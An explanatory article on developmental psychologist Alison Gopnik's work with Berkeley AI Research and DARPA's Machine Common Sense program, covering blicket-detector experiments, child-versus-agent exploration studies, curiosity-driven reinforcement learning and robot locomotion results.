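# Alison Gopnik at Berkeley AI Research and in DARPA's Machine Common Sense Program

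## How a child psychologist joined an AI laboratory and a DARPA program, to 2019

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children learn about the world. She also belongs to Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's laboratory for machine learning, computer vision, robotics and related fields. From 2019 to 2023 she was a co-principal investigator on a project in Machine Common Sense (MCS), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In one part of the program, DARPA wanted researchers to develop software within four years that could match an 18-month-old's understanding of objects, places and other people.

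Gopnik brought two ideas to AI from her work on children. The first is that children build and revise theories of the world, much as scientists do. The second is that probability theory can describe this process precisely enough for a programmer to try to reproduce it in a machine.

### Theories, probabilities and a box that lights up

The biography on Gopnik's website, *Alison Gopnik Bio*, credits her as an originator of the "theory theory" of cognitive development. In this view, a child's theory is a set of linked beliefs about causes that nobody can see directly, such as other people's thoughts. The child uses it to predict and explain events, and enough contrary evidence can overturn it. In a 1988 experiment, Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box, let them find pencils inside, and then asked what they had thought was in the box before opening it. Most five-year-olds remembered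 thinking it held candy, but many three-year-olds answered "pencils". Theory theorists think the younger children answer this way because they don't yet have a theory in which a person can believe something false, not because they have bad memories. They think children build such a theory over the next year or two as they encounter more counterexamples.

That leaves open how a child gets from evidence to a new theory. Gopnik's answer, from about 2000 on, was Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with several hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. It works out how likely the evidence would be under each one, then shifts its confidence toward those that predicted the evidence best. To test whether children do anything like this, Gopnik needed a causal system that no child had seen before, so that children could not answer from prior knowledge.

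The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Blickets look like any other block, so a child can identify them only by what they do. In the early versions, an experimenter with a hidden switch decided which blocks counted as blickets. The child watches blocks go on and off the box, then says which ones are blickets or activates the box.

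In 2001 Gopnik, David Sobel, Laura Schulz and the philosopher Clark Glymour used the machine to separate causal reasoning from simple association. In some demonstrations, block A lit the machine alone, block B did not, and the two together lit it twice. In others, B was placed on the machine by itself three times, failing once and lighting it twice. B coincided with the light on two trials out of three in both cases, so a learner who only counted coincidences would treat it the same. Three- and four-year-olds mostly said that B was not a blicket when it had lit the machine only with A, but that it was one when it had lit the machine by itself.

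In a later variant, two blocks, A and B, are placed on the machine together and it lights. Suppose that any block has a prior probability p of being a blicket, and that one blicket is enough to light the machine. The probability that B is a blicket is then p / (1 − (1 − p)²), which simplifies to 1 / (2 − p). If one block in six is a blicket, that comes to 6/11, or about 55 percent. If A then lights the machine alone, A is enough to explain both results, and the probability for B falls back to its prior, 17 percent. If A alone does nothing, B must be a blicket. When five blocks in six are blickets, seeing A work alone lowers the probability for B only from 86 percent to 83. In 2004 Sobel, Gopnik and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, ran this test with blickets made rare for some children and common for others. The four-year-olds' answers about B changed with the base rate, as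 the calculation predicts.

These results show that children's judgments follow the pattern a Bayesian learner would produce in a small task with few hypotheses, but they do not prove that children do the calculations. The method does not depend on the learner being a child, which mattered later because a software agent can be tested with the same box and blocks.

### The road to BAIR

By 2017 Gopnik was writing about AI for a general audience. *Making AI More Human* (Gopnik, 2017), an article for *Scientific American*, divided machine learning into bottom-up methods, which extract patterns from very large amounts of data, and top-down methods, which start from a general model and use it to interpret a few examples. Her main example of a bottom-up method was deep learning. Her top-down example was a 2015 program by Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and colleagues that learned unfamiliar handwritten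 characters and outperformed deep learning on the same data. Its designers gave it a general model of how people draw, stroke by stroke. Given one new character, the program inferred the strokes that had probably produced it and could then draw more of the same kind.

Gopnik thought the top-down approach fit better with what psychologists knew about children, and she had used it in her own laboratory for some 15 years. But she acknowledged that somebody has to write down the right hypotheses in advance, and that it is often unclear where a child would get them. She gave the example of a scam email from a fake academic journal, which she saw through because she understood greed and deception. She doubted that anyone is born knowing how those two lead to cons. She thought children somehow manage both to learn from one or two examples and to form new concepts from the data. This gave her a reason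 to want colleagues who built bottom-up systems, and BAIR had many of them.

The National Academy of Sciences and Gopnik's own biography list her as a member of the Berkeley AI group, and UC Tech News' *Rethinking AI* called her a "distinguished member" in October 2023. None of them gives a starting date. The author's note to the 2017 article mentions only psychology and philosophy, which is weak evidence about whether she had joined by then. Her CV lists appointments in those two subjects but none in computer science, so the membership is best understood as an affiliation that let her work with BAIR's faculty and students.

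The joint work began before the DARPA funding. In 2018 Aida Nematzadeh, Kaylee Burns, Erin Grant, Gopnik and Thomas Griffiths turned the classic tests of children's theory of mind into a reading task for question-answering software. In a typical story, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another character moves it. The software had to answer where the object really was and where the absent character would look for it. The team tried several neural networks with added memory, and all of them failed, because the task requires keeping track of somebody's false belief. Adding irrelevant sentences to the stories made the scores worse. These were small networks, built well before today's chatbots, so the result is only weak evidence about current models. The study does illustrate the group's method of taking an experiment that psychologists trust and running it on a machine.

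### What DARPA wanted

DARPA reached the same method starting from a problem in AI. In October 2018 David Gunning, an AI program manager at the agency, was preparing the MCS program as part of the $2 billion AI Next campaign. He said in Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) that common sense "has been a big problem in AI for decades". He meant the background knowledge that people never bother to state, such as whether an elephant fits through a doorway.

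Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, reviewed earlier attempts to give machines common sense. Cyc, a 35-year effort to write common sense down as logical statements, had broad coverage but was brittle, because its sharply defined symbols never quite matched what people mean by their words. NELL, a system that had been reading the Web continuously since 2010, had gathered 120 million beliefs but could do little beyond looking answers up. Gunning argued that two things had changed: neural networks could now learn to predict what happens next in a video without human labels, and developmental psychologists had done enough experiments on infants to tell engineers what to aim for.

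He proposed two strategies. The first was to build a system that reads the Web "like a research librarian" and answers questions about everyday matters. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), the formal call for proposals issued five days after the concept paper, set the standard for this system as the general knowledge of an average American adult in 2018, measured on question sets from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The second was to build a system that learns from experience, like a child. It would cover objects (intuitive physics), agents (beings that act on purpose) and places (finding one's way around). Teams taking the first approach didn't need psychologists, but DARPA expected teams taking the second to include them, which is how people like Gopnik came into the program.

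### The infant as a test

The child strategy relied on the theory of core knowledge, which the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke did most to develop. According to the theory, infants are born with separate systems for a handful of domains, each with its own principles. Gunning listed three principles for objects: an object holds together, moves along a continuous path, and starts moving only when something touches it.

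Infants cannot report what they believe, so psychologists watch for surprise. In a violation-of-expectation test, the baby sees two events, one ordinary and one impossible, and the experimenter measures how long the baby looks at each. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman ran a famous version in 1985. Five-month-olds got used to a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it swung all the way through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times. The experimenters concluded that the babies knew the box was still there and that one solid thing cannot pass through another.

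Gunning's concept paper gathered results like this into a chart of developmental milestones from birth to 18 months, with the supporting studies beside them. Some examples, with the ages of the infants in the cited studies:

| Milestone | Domain | Age in the cited study |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden object goes on existing | Objects | 2.5 months |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | Objects | 5 months |
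| Agents take the efficient route to a goal | Agents | 6 months |
| The effort an agent spends shows how much it values the goal | Agents | 10 months |

Gunning warned that readers should imagine error bars on the chart, both on the ages and on how it divided the abilities. Teams had to match the abilities of an 18-month-old by the end of the program, but they did not have to reach the milestones in the same order as infants.

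DARPA planned to test each milestone at three levels. For prediction, a system would watch a video like those psychologists show babies and give a measurable signal of surprise at what came next. DARPA did not specify the form of the signal. One natural choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the system had assigned to the event. An outcome with an assigned probability of one in two would then score 1 bit, and an outcome at one in a thousand would score about 10. For experience learning, the tester would introduce an unfamiliar object, agent or place and check whether the system learned its properties as a person would. For problem solving, the system would have to use what it knew to complete a task.

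The call set yearly targets, as the share of milestones on which a system should match human performance:

| Year | Prediction | Experience learning | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

These were planning figures. DARPA said it would not use them as pass-or-fail criteria or as the main reason to cut a team's funding. It reserved a separate award for a group that would build the tests and run them every six months.

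### MESS, and the other teams

Berkeley's entry was called MESS, for model-building, exploratory and social learning. Gopnik described the three parts in a 2019 essay for *The Wall Street Journal*. A model-building system learns how its surroundings behave, rather than just memorizing which responses earn a reward. An exploratory system seeks out the experience it needs, like a toddler emptying every kitchen cupboard. A social system learns from what people do and what they tell it.

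Gopnik named Deepak Pathak, Pulkit Agrawal and the laboratory of Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, as collaborators. Pathak and Agrawal had already built a form of curiosity into software while at Berkeley. Their 2017 method, developed with Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards for the results of its actions. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a game. Their method added an intrinsic reward. At each step the agent predicts its next observation, given the action it has chosen, and a larger error earns a larger reward. The agent therefore explores places it cannot yet predict and moves on once it can.

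An agent drawn to whatever it cannot predict could watch leaves blowing in the wind forever, because their movement never becomes predictable. To avoid this, the team had the agent make its predictions about a compressed description of the scene. A second network learned that description by guessing, from two successive observations, which action the agent had taken in between. Details that did not help with the guess, such as the movement of the leaves, tended to drop out. The agent learned to explore parts of the video games *Super Mario Bros.* and *VizDoom* without receiving any points from the games. Its exploration was very different from a child's curiosity, but it gave the psychologists something concrete to compare children with.

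Gopnik's CV lists her as co-principal investigator on an award of $9,477,951. *UC Berkeley Looks into AI Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, a notice from AFCEA, a trade association for military communications, shows that this was Berkeley's whole award, not her share. According to the notice, the Navy contracted for the work on DARPA's behalf, to run from September 9, 2019 to September 8, 2023, with about $1.5 million committed at the start. The award was legally a cooperative agreement, since DARPA had ruled out grants. The notice does not name a principal investigator, and it remains unclear who led the team.

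DARPA picked nine proposals across the program. Oregon State University won $8,741,152 for a child-strategy project led by the machine-learning researcher Alan Fern. Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020) lists his partners as Tucker Hermans, a roboticist at the University of Utah, and Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University who studies infants' behavior. They planned to train their system in a simulator that shows the world from an infant's point of view and is driven by data from real infants, according to AFCEA's *NAVWAR Pacific Asks Oregon State to Look into Artificial Intelligence*. That notice gives the number of competing proposals as 23, but the Berkeley notice and ExecutiveBiz, a news site for government contractors, give it as 42. IBM received up to $12 million, again for models with the common sense of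 an 18-month-old. The three awards totaled about $30 million.

MIT's formal role is less clear. Its researchers' ideas were certainly close to the program's. Gunning cited Tenenbaum's computer models of intuitive physics and an MIT laboratory's online experiments with babies as examples of what he had in mind. Tenenbaum and his MIT colleague Kevin Smith also organized a 2020 workshop with Gopnik, her student Eliza Kosoy, Pathak and Fern. *The Origins of Common Sense in Humans and Machines*, by Smith, Kosoy and colleagues, introduced the workshop with the same infant findings that DARPA's chart lists. But the workshop does not show that MIT had a contract, and the award notices for Berkeley and Oregon State do not mention MIT.

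### Built in, or learned?

The Berkeley project was a slightly awkward fit for a program centered on that chart. The chart has a row for each domain marked "innate", running from birth to 18 months, while Gopnik emphasized what children learn by exploring and from other people.

Both sides of this dispute think babies are born with some knowledge. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, her co-author on the theory theory, had argued since the 1990s that infants are born with theories, and that children can revise all their theories, including the ones they were born with. Core knowledge theorists think that the built-in systems stay in place for life and that later learning builds on them.

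The first argument for core knowledge is how early it appears. Infants of two and a half months cannot crawl and can barely reach, so they have had little chance to discover by experiment that hidden objects persist. Animal studies give stronger evidence because experimenters can control what the animals see. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared newly hatched chicks without any experience of one object hiding another. The chicks still searched for a vanished object behind a screen large enough to conceal it, and not behind one that was too small. Core knowledge theorists also point to limits that persist into adulthood. Infants can keep track of only about three hidden objects at once, and adults following moving objects do not manage many more, as one would expect if they still used the same system. For engineers, the lesson is to build in these basic expectations, because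 a system that already expects objects to be solid and lasting has far fewer hypotheses to consider and can learn the rest from less data.

Gopnik's side can reply that by two and a half months a baby has already spent much of its life watching things move. Looking times can also be interpreted in other ways. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the drawbridge experiment and found that infants looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box in the way, perhaps because it involved more movement. This doesn't discredit the whole literature, which includes many other designs, but it is a reason not to treat every row of the chart as settled.

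The more serious argument for her view is how children learn after the first few months. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for blickets, yet four-year-olds work them out in minutes. Children also seem to know when they need more evidence. In 2007, Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Children who had seen both levers pressed at once, and so could not tell which lever did what, kept playing with that box when they were offered a new one, while those who had seen each lever work separately went for the new box. Children are just as selective when they learn from other people. In 2011, Daphna Buchsbaum, Gopnik, Griffiths and Patrick Shafto had an adult perform a string of actions on a toy. Children tended to copy the whole string when the adult acted as a knowledgeable teacher, but were more likely to leave out the steps that did nothing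 when she claimed not to know how the toy worked. Building in the contents of the chart would give a system an 18-month-old's knowledge but none of these ways of learning, so it could not acquire what a two-year-old knows.

On the evidence available in 2019, that last argument seems the stronger guide to building machines, even if core knowledge is right about newborns. The two positions are also more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest. In a 2015 study, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to pass through a wall or hang in the air. The infants' early expectations guided their exploration. They chose to explore that toy over a new one, banging it if it had appeared to go through the wall and dropping it if it had appeared to float.

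DARPA was neutral about how systems should acquire knowledge. Teams could build it in, have their systems learn everything from scratch, or do anything in between, and Gunning acknowledged that some psychologists reject the idea of separate domains. The scoring was less neutral, because prediction came first in the schedule and had the highest targets, and a system could do well on it by having the right expectations, whatever their source. Even the tests of experience learning gave systems the experience they were meant to learn from. Systems earned no credit at any level for choosing what to look at next, the ability Gopnik and her colleagues most wanted to build.

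## Children and software agents in the same tasks, 2020 to 2022

It was hard to compare children fairly with the curious agent that Pathak and Agrawal had helped build, because psychologists usually watched children play freely with real toys, while machine-learning researchers usually measured how quickly an agent reached a goal in a video game. Gopnik's student Eliza Kosoy was the lead author of three papers that tried to solve this problem with simulated tasks that both children and software could do. Gopnik co-authored all three, along with researchers at Berkeley and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

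### Curiosity as a formula

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, calculated the agent's intrinsic reward at each step as

r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here sₜ₊₁ is what the agent observes after its action at time t, φ compresses that observation into a list of 288 numbers, and φ̂ is the list the agent predicted. The double bars and the square mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the results. The constant η sets how much curiosity counts. If the lists had only two numbers, and the agent predicted (0.2, 0.5) but observed (0.6, 0.2), the squared differences would sum to 0.25. With η = 1, the agent would receive half of that, 0.125, on top of any reward from the task.

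One test used a nine-room map in the game *Doom*. The agent earned a reward of 1 only when it found a vest, and the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. It learned to find the vest with far less practice when curiosity was part of its reward. An agent rewarded only for curiosity also learned to walk down corridors instead of bumping into walls, and it kept this skill on a new map with different textures.

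A follow-up, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), covered environments from Atari games to simulated robots and ended with a discussion of the limits of rewarding prediction error. One limit is that the formula could keep rewarding an agent indefinitely for using a remote control that switches a television to a random channel. The change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so φ is likely to retain information about the picture, but the agent can never learn to predict the next channel.

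### Thirty children in a maze

Kosoy began with a pilot study, *Curiouser and Curiouser* (Kosoy, Pathak and colleagues, 2019), which found that children readily explored virtual mazes without prompting. It showed their exploration side by side with that of Pathak's curious agent.

For the larger study, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, used DeepMind Lab, a program that shows 3D mazes from a first-person view and that DeepMind had built for training agents. Children aged four and five steered with a custom controller that offered the same four moves an agent would have. They first explored for three minutes with no goal. Then they searched for a gummy in a maze with the same layout, and finally they searched again with the most direct route blocked. The team planned to test 50 children. In their workshop slides, Kosoy and colleagues gave results for 30, whom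 they had sorted into three groups by how much of the maze each child covered in the free phase:

| Group | Children | Share of maze explored | Average steps to the gummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 9 | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 10 | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 11 | 71% | 66 |

The team thought that children had built a mental map while wandering and then used it. This is plausible, but the study could not establish it. The researchers did not assign children to explore more or less, so the high explorers may have been better at mazes to begin with. The medium explorers covered twice as much ground as the low explorers but saved only six steps. Once the direct route was blocked, the team found no relationship between exploring and finding the gummy, although the pilot had suggested one.

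Kosoy and colleagues also compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a standard algorithm that follows a path to its end, then returns to the last untried branch. They scored only junctions and dead ends, because a child in a corridor has little choice. The children's moves matched the algorithm 89.61 percent of the time in free exploration and 96.04 percent when they were looking for the gummy. The team took this to mean that children search more systematically when they have a goal. But the children always searched for the gummy second, in a layout they already knew, so the higher figure could reflect memory as much as a more systematic search. A child who remembered the way and walked straight there would also match depth-first search almost perfectly, because the algorithm's main rule is not to revisit places while an adjacent one is still unvisited.

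In the paper, Kosoy and colleagues predicted how RL agents would explore these mazes but reported no measurements of one. They called their data preliminary. They argued that, with most exploration bonuses, an agent has to reach an interesting area by chance before the bonus can bring it back. They therefore expected that most RL agents would not search as the children had. Their slides list an exception, methods that send an agent toward places it is uncertain about. Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020), in *Exploring exploration*, a blog version of the paper, still listed a comparison with RL agents as a next step. In a conference abstract also titled *Exploring Exploration*, the team described comparing children's moves, turn by turn, with those of the curious agent and depth-first search, but gave no figures.

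That abstract described a second experiment, with 60 children aged four to six. Some followed a trail of apples to the goal, which imitates the frequent rewards that RL agents learn best from, while the others explored without a trail. The team expected the children with apples to struggle later, when the route they had learned was blocked. In the early data, these children explored less but coped with the blocked route just as well as the others, and the team did not know why. The acknowledgments in the 2020 paper list the DARPA program and a National Science Foundation fellowship.

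### What kind of machine is it?

Mazes test whether someone can learn a layout. Gopnik's theory of development is mostly about causes, so the next study again used the blicket detector, a box that lights up for some blocks and not others.

The question was whether children could discover a causal overhypothesis by themselves, meaning a belief about what kind of causal rule applies, which narrows the search for the particular cause. In a strange apartment, for example, somebody who knows that wall switches control lights only has to find the right switch, while somebody who has no idea how lights work might try knocking on the walls. With blickets, the rule can be disjunctive, where one blicket is enough to light the machine, or conjunctive, where it takes two together. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik found that preschoolers learned the conjunctive rule more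 readily than adults. But the researchers chose which blocks to demonstrate, so the experiment did not show whether children could produce the evidence themselves.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a virtual detector to 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. Each child first watched a video of two other detectors. For about half the children, the video showed one conjunctive and one disjunctive detector; for the rest, it was ambiguous. Each child then got a third detector with three new objects and heard that it might work like either of the first two. This detector was conjunctive for half the children and disjunctive for the others, which made four groups of 20 to 23. Two of the three objects were always blickets, but nobody told the children that. They could test any combination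 of objects until they had nothing else to try, for up to ten minutes.

In every group, children took less than 25 seconds on average to light the machine and then kept testing for more than two minutes. They made about 12 tests each under either rule. Of the children who had seen both rules in the video, 71 percent produced enough evidence to determine the answer, compared with 32 percent of the others.

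These percentages describe the evidence, not what the children concluded from it. Children in all four groups were more likely to call something a blicket if it was one, but those who had seen both rules and were exploring a disjunctive machine did clearly better than the rest. Kosoy and colleagues did not ask the children to choose between the two rules, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer at that age. In the published version, Kosoy and colleagues thanked only their research assistants, so the paper does not link the study to the DARPA grant.

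### How few tests would be enough?

The team compared the children with ideal learners, programs that choose the best tests for a fixed list of hypotheses. With objects A, B and C, the list has 11 possible machines. Seven are disjunctive, since any one, two or three of the objects could be blickets. Four are conjunctive, since at least two objects must be blickets.

The arithmetic below uses the paper's list and treats all 11 machines as equally likely, but it is not in the paper. If a test has probability q of lighting the machine, its expected information in bits is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two outcomes are equally likely.

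| First test | Machines that would light | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 of 11 | 0.95 bits |
| Two objects | 8 of 11 | 0.85 bits |
| All three objects | 11 of 11 | 0 bits |

Kosoy and colleagues warned against rewarding an agent only for turning on the light. Putting all three objects on the machine always lights it but gives no information, and the agent would learn to do this every time and never explore.

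The ideal learner starts by testing one object, say C. If the machine lights, the rule must be disjunctive, and testing A and B separately identifies it, for three tests in total. If the machine stays dark, seven possibilities remain. The learner then tests B and C together and needs one or two more tests. With this plan, five of the 11 machines take three tests and six take four, so the average is (5 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 11 = 39/11, or about 3.55. Kosoy and colleagues reported the same figure for their best model. With 11 equally likely answers, no series of yes-or-no tests can have a lower average.

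### Were the children inefficient?

By that standard, the children made too many tests, about 12 when three or four would have been enough, and many still stopped too early. Many of the extra tests were repeats. Children who had seen both rules made 14 tests on average but tried only about five different combinations.

Kosoy and colleagues favored another explanation, that the children were testing possibilities not on the list. About two-thirds of them placed the same objects in different orders, as if order might matter. Some repeated a test, as if the machine might work only some of the time. One child found the rule quickly and then checked whether order or chance played a part.

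Repeating a test is a waste of time only if the machine is known to be reliable. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the right blocks always light the machine or that they light it half the time. After one success, the odds favor the reliable machine by two to one, and a second try would provide about 0.32 bits of information on average, much less than a good new test.

The data do not show whether the children were testing an idea about order. Children who had seen both rules could have worked out that order was irrelevant, yet 66.7 percent of them varied it, against 65 percent of the others. If they were testing such an idea, one would expect the clearer video to have made some difference. Some children may just have put the blocks back without caring which went first. Explaining behavior this way is also risky, because a long enough list of hypotheses can make almost anything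 look sensible. A better test, which the paper does not include, would be to write down the longer list and see whether it predicts children's next moves.

Other research makes the generous reading more plausible. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) compared children and adults in a task where exploring risked losses. The children explored more and also learned more. In *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, Jiang and Lucas (2024) proposed a model in which people look for information about general rules as well as about the case in front of them. If so, a test that looks wasteful on one machine may help with the next. Some of the 85 children were probably looking for general rules and others were just playing, but the study cannot show how many.

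### The same machine for software

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues turned the virtual detector into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing software. They acknowledged the MESS grant by name, along with DeepMind and the Templeton Foundation. Kosoy and colleagues published a version at the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 conference. The results are historical because every system in the paper dates from 2022 or earlier.

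The team simplified the task for the software, which received the objects as symbols instead of pictures, could place several at once, and got the result of every placement without pressing a button. After exploring, it had to label the three objects in a quiz, scoring 1 point for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one, for a maximum of 3.

Kosoy and colleagues trained two common deep RL methods, A2C and PPO2, for up to 3 million steps. Both adjust a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Versions with memory did much better than those without. The team then tested agents on machines left out of training, for example by training an agent only on conjunctive machines and testing it on both kinds. None of the agents did well on the unfamiliar machines. The team concluded that the agents had mainly memorized patterns, but added that a handful of possible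 machines may be too few to learn anything general from.

Even in the held-out tests, the agents could quickly tell a conjunctive machine from a disjunctive one, but they could not work out which objects were blickets. They had apparently learned something about the general rule, which the benchmark was designed to make difficult. The task was also very small. Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation, reached the maximum score after 292 steps on average, though it cannot generalize to new machines.

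The children and agents used the same detector, but differences in their prior experience make the comparison less exact. An agent trained only on conjunctive machines had no reason to expect any other kind, while the better-informed children had seen both. Kosoy and colleagues described such tasks as "easily mastered by children", which is too strong because, in their own earlier data, 29 percent of the children who had seen both rules still did not produce enough evidence. Children needed far fewer tests than the deep RL agents, but they had four or five years of experience with objects and machines, while the agents started with none.

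The clearest evidence that software explored too little came from decision transformers, networks that learn from records of earlier play and then choose actions that fit a target score. Some of the records came from an agent that moved at random and usually went to the quiz too soon. Its chance of still exploring after t steps was 1/2ᵗ, so it explored beyond three steps in only one episode in eight, though even an ideal learner needs at least three tests. Transformers trained on these records scored 0.16 on average. Forcing the random agent to explore for five steps first raised the score to 2.06, and 15 steps raised it to 2.37. The rise from 0.16 to 2.37 means that wrong labels fell from about 1.4 per quiz to 0.3. The extra exploration was still random, so the improvement came from more evidence, not from better-chosen tests. Forced exploration made the ordinary RL agents worse.

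The team also tried two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompts gave a description of the machines and a full set of test results, so the models did not have to explore. When the description revealed both rules, the models picked the right one in five cases out of six. They were worse at naming the blickets, and only four of their 12 lists were fully correct. GPT-3 always included the real blickets but added up to seven other objects, some of them from the earlier machines. PaLM did best when the prompt stated the two rules outright, which nobody had done for the children.

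Twelve answers, one for each combination of model, prompt style and condition, are far too few to rank the models or estimate how often they would fail. They also don't indicate how later systems would perform. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, choosing its own tests on a similar machine with four objects, got both the rule and the objects right in 22 of 24 conjunctive trials and all 24 disjunctive ones.

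## Walking robots and DARPA's infant-style tests, 2021 to 2025

In June 2022, DARPA announced robotics results from Machine Common Sense, including a four-legged robot from Berkeley that could walk over changing terrain (DARPA, 2022). The robot used rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method that adjusts its walking to slippery ground or a heavy load within a fraction of a second. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) had described the method a year earlier in *RMA*. Ashish Kumar and Jitendra Malik worked at Berkeley, and Zipeng Fu and Deepak Pathak at Carnegie Mellon University. Gopnik was not an author, and the paper does not draw on research about child development. Its closest link to psychology is a remark that people adjust their walking to soft soil, heavy loads and sprained ankles. The acknowledgments describe a joint project between BAIR and Facebook's AI laboratory that MCS had "recently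 also supported", so the work probably began without DARPA.

### How the robot adapts

Kumar and colleagues did all the training in simulation, in two phases, because a robot learning to walk on real rocks would break before it learned to do it well.

In the first phase, the software had information that a real robot lacks. The simulator supplied 17 numbers, e, covering the weight and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction of the ground and its height under the feet. One neural network, μ, compressed these into eight numbers, z. A second network, the base policy π, combined z with the robot's current state, x, and its previous action to choose a target angle for each joint:

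zₜ = μ(eₜ), aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The team trained both networks together with reinforcement learning. The robot was rewarded for moving forward at up to 0.35 meters per second and penalized for wasted energy, jerky movements and hard footfalls. When the full penalties applied from the start, it learned to stand still, so the team began with very small penalties and raised them gradually. Training took about a day on a desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion simulated steps.

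The 17 numbers aren't available on a real robot, but the commands sent to its joints and the resulting movements are, and the difference between them depends on the ground and the load. In the second phase, the team trained a third network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The true z was available in simulation, so the module could be trained to reduce the squared error, ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖², where ẑ is its estimate. During this training the robot walked using the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, so the module learned from many stumbles as well. If the robot had used the true values, the training data would have contained only good walking.

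The module does not have to work out the friction or the weight correctly. Different conditions can affect the legs in the same way, and then the same response will do for both. In simulation, estimating the original 17 numbers worked much worse:

| Method | Successful trials in simulation |
|---|---|
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Estimating the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% |
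| One policy trained to tolerate all conditions | 62.4% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Base policy given the true values | 76.2% |

RMA therefore closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the base policy without the module and the same policy with perfect information.

The team then put the software, without retraining it, on a 12-kilogram robot with no camera. The robot never failed on sand, mud or tall vegetation. It succeeded in 70 percent of trials going down steps on a hiking trail, 80 percent crossing piles of cement and pebbles, and 90 percent crossing oily plastic with its feet wrapped in plastic. It could carry up to 12 kilograms. Most of the indoor comparisons used only five trials per method, so the 80 percent success rate for stepping down 15 centimeters means four out of five. Sudden drops and rocks that blocked several legs at once could still make the robot fall.

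### Cassie and the four-fingered hand

DARPA's announcement included two results from the Oregon State team, and both look weaker in the original papers. In the first, Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk with shifting loads. DARPA said that before this training, Cassie fell immediately. *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads* (Dao, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports this in simulation for only one load, a pole with a swinging weight at each end. A controller trained without loads passed 0.14 percent of trials with the pole, but more than 97 percent with a cart or a sloshing water jug. Training with the pole raised the pass rate for that load to 96 percent. The real Cassie could then carry the pole, but at no more than 0.8 meters per second, compared with 2.5 in simulation.

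The second result came from the University of Utah, where a robot hand learned partly by choosing which grasps to practice in simulation. It sometimes tried the grasp most likely to work, sometimes one whose outcome it was unsure of, and sometimes one unlike those it had tried before. DARPA reported a success rate of over 93 percent on new objects, against 78 percent for existing methods. *Multi-Fingered Active Grasp Learning* (Lu, Van der Merwe and Hermans, 2020) gives those figures only for grasps from the side, based on 14 successes in 15 attempts and 11 in 14. Over all 40 attempts, the rates were 50 percent and 32.5 percent. The model that chose some of its own practice trained on about 6,600 grasps, while a conventional model trained on about 9,000 reached 52.5 percent. Needing less data is useful, and of the three robots this one came closest to the exploration that Gopnik wanted to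 study, although she had no part in it.

### Is better walking common sense?

Howard Shrobe, who ran MCS at the time, argued for the robots in Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*, saying that AI systems were brittle and lacked an ordinary person's common sense. He imagined a robot mechanic that could read a repair manual and do the job because it already knew what the manual left out. In C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022), he suggested that such robots could replace soldiers in dangerous situations. The article put the cost of the whole program at $70 million.

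This argument has some merit. RMA infers hidden conditions from their effects, as children do with a blicket detector, and it copes with stairs although its training included none. Learning to move is also part of infancy. Karen Adolph, the psychologist on the Oregon State team, found in the 1990s that babies who had just started crawling would plunge down slopes far too steep for them. They judged slopes better over weeks of practice, then made the same mistake again when they started to walk.

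Unlike those babies, the RMA robot was no longer learning, because its networks stay fixed once training ends. On an oily patch it updates its estimate of eight numbers, but crossing that patch does not prepare it for the next one. Nor does it decide whether a slope is worth attempting. Cockroaches also adjust their gait to rough ground, and few people would take that as evidence that they understand objects or other minds.

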